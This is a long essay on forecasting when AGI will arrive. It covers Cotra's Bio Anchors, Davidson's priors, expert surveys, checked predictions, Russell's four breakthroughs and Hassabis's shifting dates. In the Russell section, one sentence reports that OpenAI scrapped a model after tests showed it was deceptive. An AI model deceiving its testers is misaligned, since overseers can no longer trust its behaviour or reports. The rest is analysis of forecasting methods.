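In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts Cotra's assumed growth at 3.6 times a year, which would cover the distance in about 22 years. Her median date, in the 2050s, was later than that rate implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it was very large. Epoch AI later estimated the actual growth at about 10.7 times a year, which would cover the distance in under 12 years.

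Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Her main evidence was a study showing that the computation needed to match AlexNet at image recognition had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later work suggested that progress was instead faster in frontier AI, where much more room for improvement remained. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

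### Where the missing ideas went

Cotra's method still includes unknown steps. The trend in efficiency comes partly from past ideas, such as the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found in 2022. Extending the trend assumes that people will keep having such ideas at about the same rate, even though nobody can say what they will be. Anyone who adds a separate delay for each missing idea may therefore count some of them twice.

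Some ideas may not fit the trend because they make something possible that no affordable amount of computation could do before. Cotra allowed for this by distinguishing steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which makes an impossible training run feasible. The brain anchor shows that some method can produce general intelligence with a brain's computation, but not whether developers have found that method or how likely such a breakthrough is. If continual learning requires a different kind of system, a company could reach Cotra's target and still not have AGI.

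Yudkowsky made a related criticism. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. But he thought this was a reason to expect AGI sooner, because if deep learning wouldn't produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander thinks this reasoning was right, although the new paradigm hasn't appeared. He sees the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in one of the trends, too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

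Alexander judges the forecast mostly favourably. Cotra correctly expected that computation would drive progress and that companies would build giant data centres. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. But Cotra's original forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many people now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the most important growth rates, ignoring their uncertainty.

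*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating how much computation AGI needs was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If her estimate was a thousand times too high, correcting it brings AGI forward by about five years at her assumed growth rate, but by only three at the actual rate. Alexander is therefore right that growth was the bigger source of error in the date, unless her estimate of the computation needed was wrong by a much larger factor.

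Both of them are judging a forecast about something that hasn't happened. Most forecasters now expect an earlier date than the 2050s, but they could be wrong too. Growth of 10.7 times a year since 2020 would have covered about half of Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude by 2026. Nobody will know whether the remaining half is the right estimate until someone builds AGI or passes her target without building it.

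Forecasters also extend trends in what AI can do. METR, a research group, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and how often AI completes it. According to Alexander, the best models in 2026 were approaching tasks that take people a day. Suppose that AGI needs to handle tasks that take a month, about 21 times as long as a working day, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every five months. AGI would then be 4.4 doublings, or about 22 months, away. This estimate assumes that AI will have taken all the missing steps by the time it can handle month-long tasks, and that the tasks used for the measurement require those steps. But if the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, the trend can continue even if AI never learns to get better at a job.

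### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* deliberately uses very little information. It ignores what AI can do and asks what we should expect if all we knew was how long people had tried to build AGI without success. One version treats every year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. If the first year's chance was 1 in $m$, then after $n$ failed years the chance for the next year is $1/(m+n)$. The chance of waiting more than $t$ further years is:

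$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{m+n-1}{m+n-1+t}$$

This is the formula from Lindy's Law, with $a$ replaced by $m+n-1$. One of Davidson's central choices was $m = 300$. By the end of 2020 there had been $n = 64$ years without AGI, so $a$ was 363, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%. In effect, he added 299 imaginary years of failure to the real ones, because people rarely achieve anything so ambitious in a given year.

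Davidson also measured attempts by research effort and by computation. Both were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 contained more attempts, which raised the estimated chance of artificial general intelligence by then. His overall estimate was about 8%.

The choice of $m$ includes an assumption about the unknown steps. Someone who thinks AGI needs many difficult ideas would choose a larger $m$, and further years of failure would be slow to show whether that choice was wrong. By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failed years, and the yearly version still gives about a 4% chance of AGI in the next 15. Machines had meanwhile learned to hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, but the formula doesn't account for any of that. Davidson meant it as a starting point to combine with other evidence, so it is better as a check on confident claims that AGI is impossible soon than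 as a forecast by itself.

### What people close to an advance can see

Asking the researchers nearest to the next breakthrough may not be a reliable alternative to these models. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that even they often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

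Yudkowsky thinks such estimates mostly reflect how the problem feels to someone who doesn't know how to solve it, and that feeling is much the same whether the solution is two or 50 years away. Researchers also judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work is with current tools. But people at the frontier always work on things that are barely possible, so the work will still feel hard shortly before AGI arrives.

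He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot wouldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, Levesque's pronoun puzzles. The prediction about the puzzles narrowly came true, as a language model scored 90% in late 2019, about a year after the deadline.

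Wright and Fermi make good stories because they succeeded so soon. But people have said for decades that fusion power was a few decades away, and it still is. Yudkowsky accepts that a forecast of 50 years is sometimes correct, but he argues that people would make it whether or not it was, so the forecast is poor evidence. The same argument applies to researchers who feel sure that AGI is close, so it supports wide uncertainty rather than an early date.

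He also argued that another breakthrough wouldn't help much with the estimate, because "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed". This fits the years since 2017 well, as researchers have produced LLMs, chatbots and reasoning models but still disagree about whether zero, one or several more ideas are needed.

Some people may get a short warning. Three months before his reactor worked, Fermi no longer thought a chain reaction was impossible, because he knew how to build the reactor. Nearly everyone else learned about atomic energy from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky concludes that the timing depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders would have to identify those people and believe them.

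## What expert surveys and past forecasts show

Someone who can't tell which experts to believe can ask many of them and compare the answers. Researchers have polled specialists about human-level machines since 1972, and others have collected individual predictions going back to 1950. Where the predicted date for general intelligence is still in the future, nobody can check it yet, but by December 2026 some of the forecasters' guesses about particular tasks had come true or failed.

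### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community while 24 experienced researchers were writing a report on the state of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

Respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, reported that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered every current approach, though journalists often presented the result as a verdict on language models, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as scaling. Reinforcement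 learning on checkable problems already existed when AAAI published the results in March 2025, so using a thousand times more of it might count as scaling up, while adding a new way of storing memories would not.

Nothing since then has refuted the majority view, because nobody has built a system widely accepted as AGI. But the evidence has changed a good deal since early 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old and could solve almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and few problems in research mathematics. Some respondents who answered "unlikely" might now answer differently. The panel's list of weaknesses, as The Decoder summarised it, included long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Of these, continual learning and memory remain the strongest examples of what is missing.

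The AAAI survey's answer on symbolic techniques, meaning programs that apply explicit rules as Cyc did, is easier to test. Of those who answered, 61.8% said a system would need at least 50% symbolic techniques to reach human-level reasoning. Only a little over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so this majority was about 160 people. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 were language models, which are neural networks. They can call proof checkers and run programs, which arguably makes them partly symbolic, but explicit rules probably do less than half of their reasoning.

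### The latest dates

The newest large survey of forecast dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They seem to take the work seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

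The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's estimates, made in April and May 2026, of when AGI would arrive. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

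These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Including it gives roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\%\ \text{by 2039}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%\ \text{by 2050}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%\ \text{by 2065}$$

so the experts' chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. This is only approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate questions.

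The table compares these answers with older ones. The earliest comes from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who polled people attending a lecture series in London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more.

| Asked in | Respondents | Target | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Lecture audience in London | Human-level machine intelligence | Most said 2022 or later |
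| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI authors | All tasks, better and cheaper than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI authors | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 | Panel experts | AGI, if agreed before 2100 | 2050 |

Between 2012 and 2026 machines learned to converse, write software and prove theorems, yet the median date stayed between 2040 and 2061. Specialists may have expected about that much progress all along, or they may give a date a few decades away when they don't know. The panel's date of 2050 is later than the AI authors' 2047, even though the panel's target leaves out physical work and allows much higher costs. But the two groups are different, so this doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic.

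### One outcome with two dates

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rows come from one series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the latest. In October 2023, they emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, reaching about 18,500 working addresses, and offered each person $50 to take part. The response rate was 15%, compared with 21% for the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

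Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be nearly the same, since occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

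Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups gave different dates. They told the people who considered tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who considered jobs first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not, in which case the later date accounts for obstacles that the other group overlooked. The later date may instead show that people find it hard to imagine a whole profession disappearing, even when they accept that machines could do each part of the work.

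The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the others estimated the chance by fixed years. On the task question, the median was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. The shift was still real, because even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022.

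Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number and showed examples of other unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

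Only 7.6% of the AI authors said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means that most of the dates came from AI experts who had spent little time on the question.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year. The combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The table compares the forecasts for some of the tasks with the evidence available by December 2026.

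| Task | Even odds | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | Models in Epoch AI's test did this repeatedly |
| Solve a problem from a list of long-unsolved ones in mathematics | After 2033 | Achieved |
| Run a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference | After 2033 | Both papers rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' test |
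| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and also choose them | After 2033 | Proofs achieved, choice of theorems not shown |
| Install the wiring in a new house | After 2033 | Not shown |

The mathematics forecast was at least seven years too late. Grace and colleagues required a machine to take a list of problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". OpenAI's October 2026 batch fits this closely, since the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous problem, fits less well. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as a machine-verified proof that AI helped to produce, and says human researchers still supply the initial strategies in such work.

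Experts had more recent information when they joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025, but many were still too cautious about mathematics. When they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040, the middle half gave answers between 30% and 81%, and a tenth gave 10% or less. AI did one or the other little more than a year later.

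Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, although the problems change and a later set could be harder.

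In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts gave even odds that the task length would reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled every five months, it would reach eight hours about seven months after the Mythos result.

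Forecasters have done better on some other questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In the same exercise, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected AGI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well without knowing when AGI will come, and much of the disagreement is about what high scores lead to.

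Forecasts have also been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues compared new forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that respondents now gave later dates for 15 of them. The new respondents apparently thought that AI researchers in 2016 had expected progress too soon on many narrow tasks, such as those involving robots or video games.

### Russell's four breakthroughs

It is hard to tell from a forecast date which abilities people think are missing. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, named four areas in which AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and warned that there might be others.

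Russell began with language and common sense. He wanted machines to gain knowledge by reading, but saw the problem that had troubled Lenat, which is that reading already requires knowledge. Language models have largely solved this problem, by a method Russell didn't expect to work so well.

His second item was the cumulative learning of concepts and theories. Physicists detected gravitational waves by building a detector based on concepts that earlier scientists had worked out, rather than by looking for patterns in raw measurements, and they knew from Einstein's theory what sort of signal to look for. Models in 2026 can use existing concepts in this way and sometimes add to them, as with the new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But a model with fixed weights can't build up its own understanding over years, except through notes or retraining, so this breakthrough is at best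 half complete.

Russell used "discovering actions" to mean finding useful large steps, so that a machine can plan without considering every small movement. He estimated that a PhD takes about a trillion muscle movements, but a student plans it as reading papers and running experiments. Coding agents can now plan hours of work, but they learned most of their large steps, such as writing a test or tracing a bug, from people who had already named them. ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence of whether models can discover steps themselves, because its games don't come with named steps. Leading models made almost no progress on these games in May 2026, but GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of them in September. It is still unknown whether models can discover useful steps for projects on the scale of a PhD.

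The last item was managing mental activity, or deciding what is worth thinking about. Reinforcement learning has taught models to spend longer on hard problems and to drop an approach that isn't working. Yet the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at judging which ideas deserved more of their time. Models have this ability, but it is unreliable, especially when they have no quick way to check their progress.

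Seven years after the book, AI has achieved most of one item on the list and part of each of the others. The list was a good guide to what would remain difficult, perhaps partly because its later items are so broad that it is hard to tell when a machine has achieved them.

Russell didn't think language models had settled the matter. In 2025 he told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed to him "misplaced", a remark Landymore also quotes. By October 2026 his public concern was controlling AI. When OpenAI scrapped a model after tests showed it was deceptive, he commented, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Someone can worry about controlling these systems while believing they still lack a lot, so we can't infer from the remark how many of his four breakthroughs he now thinks remain.

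### Hassabis moves his date

Demis Hassabis agrees that important abilities are missing, but in October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His Einstein Test suggests that he also requires original scientific thought, so an easier definition doesn't explain why his date is earlier than the expert panel's.

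The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, recalls that Hassabis had long predicted AGI in five to ten years and shortened this to three to five early in 2026. In April he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year, which put the middle of his range at June 2030. Four months later, in October, the middle of his range was April 2029, 14 months earlier.

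Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence arrives, and 2026 brought plenty of it. But if Hassabis could have predicted in June that he would soon choose an earlier date, he should have chosen it then. Frequent changes in one direction usually mean that a forecaster is adjusting too slowly or is following opinion in the field. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his forecast. In 2011 he put its average at 2028, and in 2023 he still gave even odds of AGI by that year.

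*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, an essay written when Hassabis still expected AGI to take longer, argues that his timeline doesn't fit his own list of gaps. The author thinks Hassabis isn't sure the list is complete, and can't see what could justify his confidence that researchers would fill the gaps so soon. The author suggests forecasting each research problem separately. That would help show where people disagree, though the dates would be hard to combine if one method solved several problems at once.

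Hassabis's estimate deserves some weight because he can see unpublished work, but he also leads a company that gains from the belief that AGI is near. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these influences his estimate. Most of the panel's experts are evidently unpersuaded, since they put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%.

### Studies of older forecasts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Only 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

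Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predicted dates for AGI looked much like everyone else's, and many writers repeated this. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads surveys of AI researchers, found that the conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When she and her colleagues regrouped the predictors, people working specifically on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

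The study has other limits. Its collectors gathered whatever statements they could find rather than a random sample, and Armstrong and Sotala had to turn vague remarks into single years. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so nobody could score them. The pattern of 15 to 25 years is better evidence of how people make predictions than of how accurate those predictions are.

In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser used histories of the field and a similar collection of dated forecasts. He found that hopes for human-level AI were highest between 1956 and about 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as likely to happen soon, partly because they had learned from earlier disappointments. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems, so its collapse is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts than people often assume.

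About 70% of the forecasts Muehlhauser graphed came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of each group influenced one another, so a hundred such forecasts contain far less information than a hundred independent ones. Muehlhauser also wondered whether he would have recognised the early optimism as a mistake at the time. He guessed he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms persuasive, but wasn't sure.

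### Why forecasters go wrong

Dreyfus blamed the first-step fallacy, an idea he took from Bar-Hillel. Researchers get a program to do something simple and assume that steady improvement will take it the rest of the way. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, when climbing trees could bring it closer but never get it there.

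Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* describes four fallacies. The first is to assume that progress on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence. Chess programs such as Deep Blue got better at chess without gaining other abilities. The second is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. The third is to be misled by names. In 1976 McDermott mocked colleagues for calling part of a program UNDERSTAND, and suggested they rename it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell found the same problem in benchmarks named after reading or understanding, because a machine can pass one without having that ability. The fourth is to think that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without anything like a body or emotions.

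The first three fallacies explain a good deal of past optimism. The fourth has looked less like a fallacy since language models learned mathematics and programming without bodies. We can't tell in advance whether a prediction commits the first, because some first steps do lead to the goal. In 2019, GPT-2 wrote rambling stories and often lost track of who was in them. Someone who predicted then that much larger versions would write working software would have seemed to be committing the first fallacy, but would have been right.

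All four also explain why people expect too much, but the forecasts about Winograd schemas, Millennium Prize problems and hard programming tasks were wrong because people expected too little. One likely cause is that experts imagine a machine progressing as a person would. Mathematicians spend years learning before they prove anything important, so a system that makes silly arithmetic mistakes seems many years from doing the same. Another is that respondents base their answers on the last model they tried, which may be a year old. Correcting only for hype would push these low forecasts even lower.

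### The predictions people remember

Failed predictions make good stories, so writers repeat them, often in a stronger form. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop predicted that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", but it is often cited as an example of early arrogance, as if it had promised to solve AI in one summer. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Muehlhauser concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known early predictions.

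Some early forecasts really were optimistic. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But most of Michie's audience in 1972 said AGI was at least 50 years away, and 50 years later it still did not exist. Histories of AI forecasting rarely mention such cautious forecasts, because those forecasts did not turn out wrong.

Some famous failed forecasts were also right about what machines could do but wrong about when. In the same talk as the chess prediction, Simon said that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years, and by 2026 machines had clearly proved important theorems. Even if the 1996 proof counts as important enough, Simon was wrong about the date by nearly three decades.

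Correct guesses are also a selected sample, because people look for them after they know what happened. A vague remark can look far-sighted if it would have fitted many different futures. The most useful guesses are therefore specific ones that explained why something would happen, and Turing's 1950 proposal for learning machines is among the best.

Turing estimated that programming a machine by hand to play the imitation game would take about 60 people 50 years, or 3,000 person-years, if they worked at his speed and threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. Lenat's team later spent about 2,000 person-years writing rules for Cyc and didn't finish.

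Turing's alternative was to build a simple machine like a child's mind and educate it. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to make good behaviour more likely, much as reinforcement learning does. Turing realised that this alone would be too slow and wanted the teacher to use language as well. He also expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine, which is still true of the people who train language models. He was wrong, though, to think that a child's brain might contain so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, and that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.
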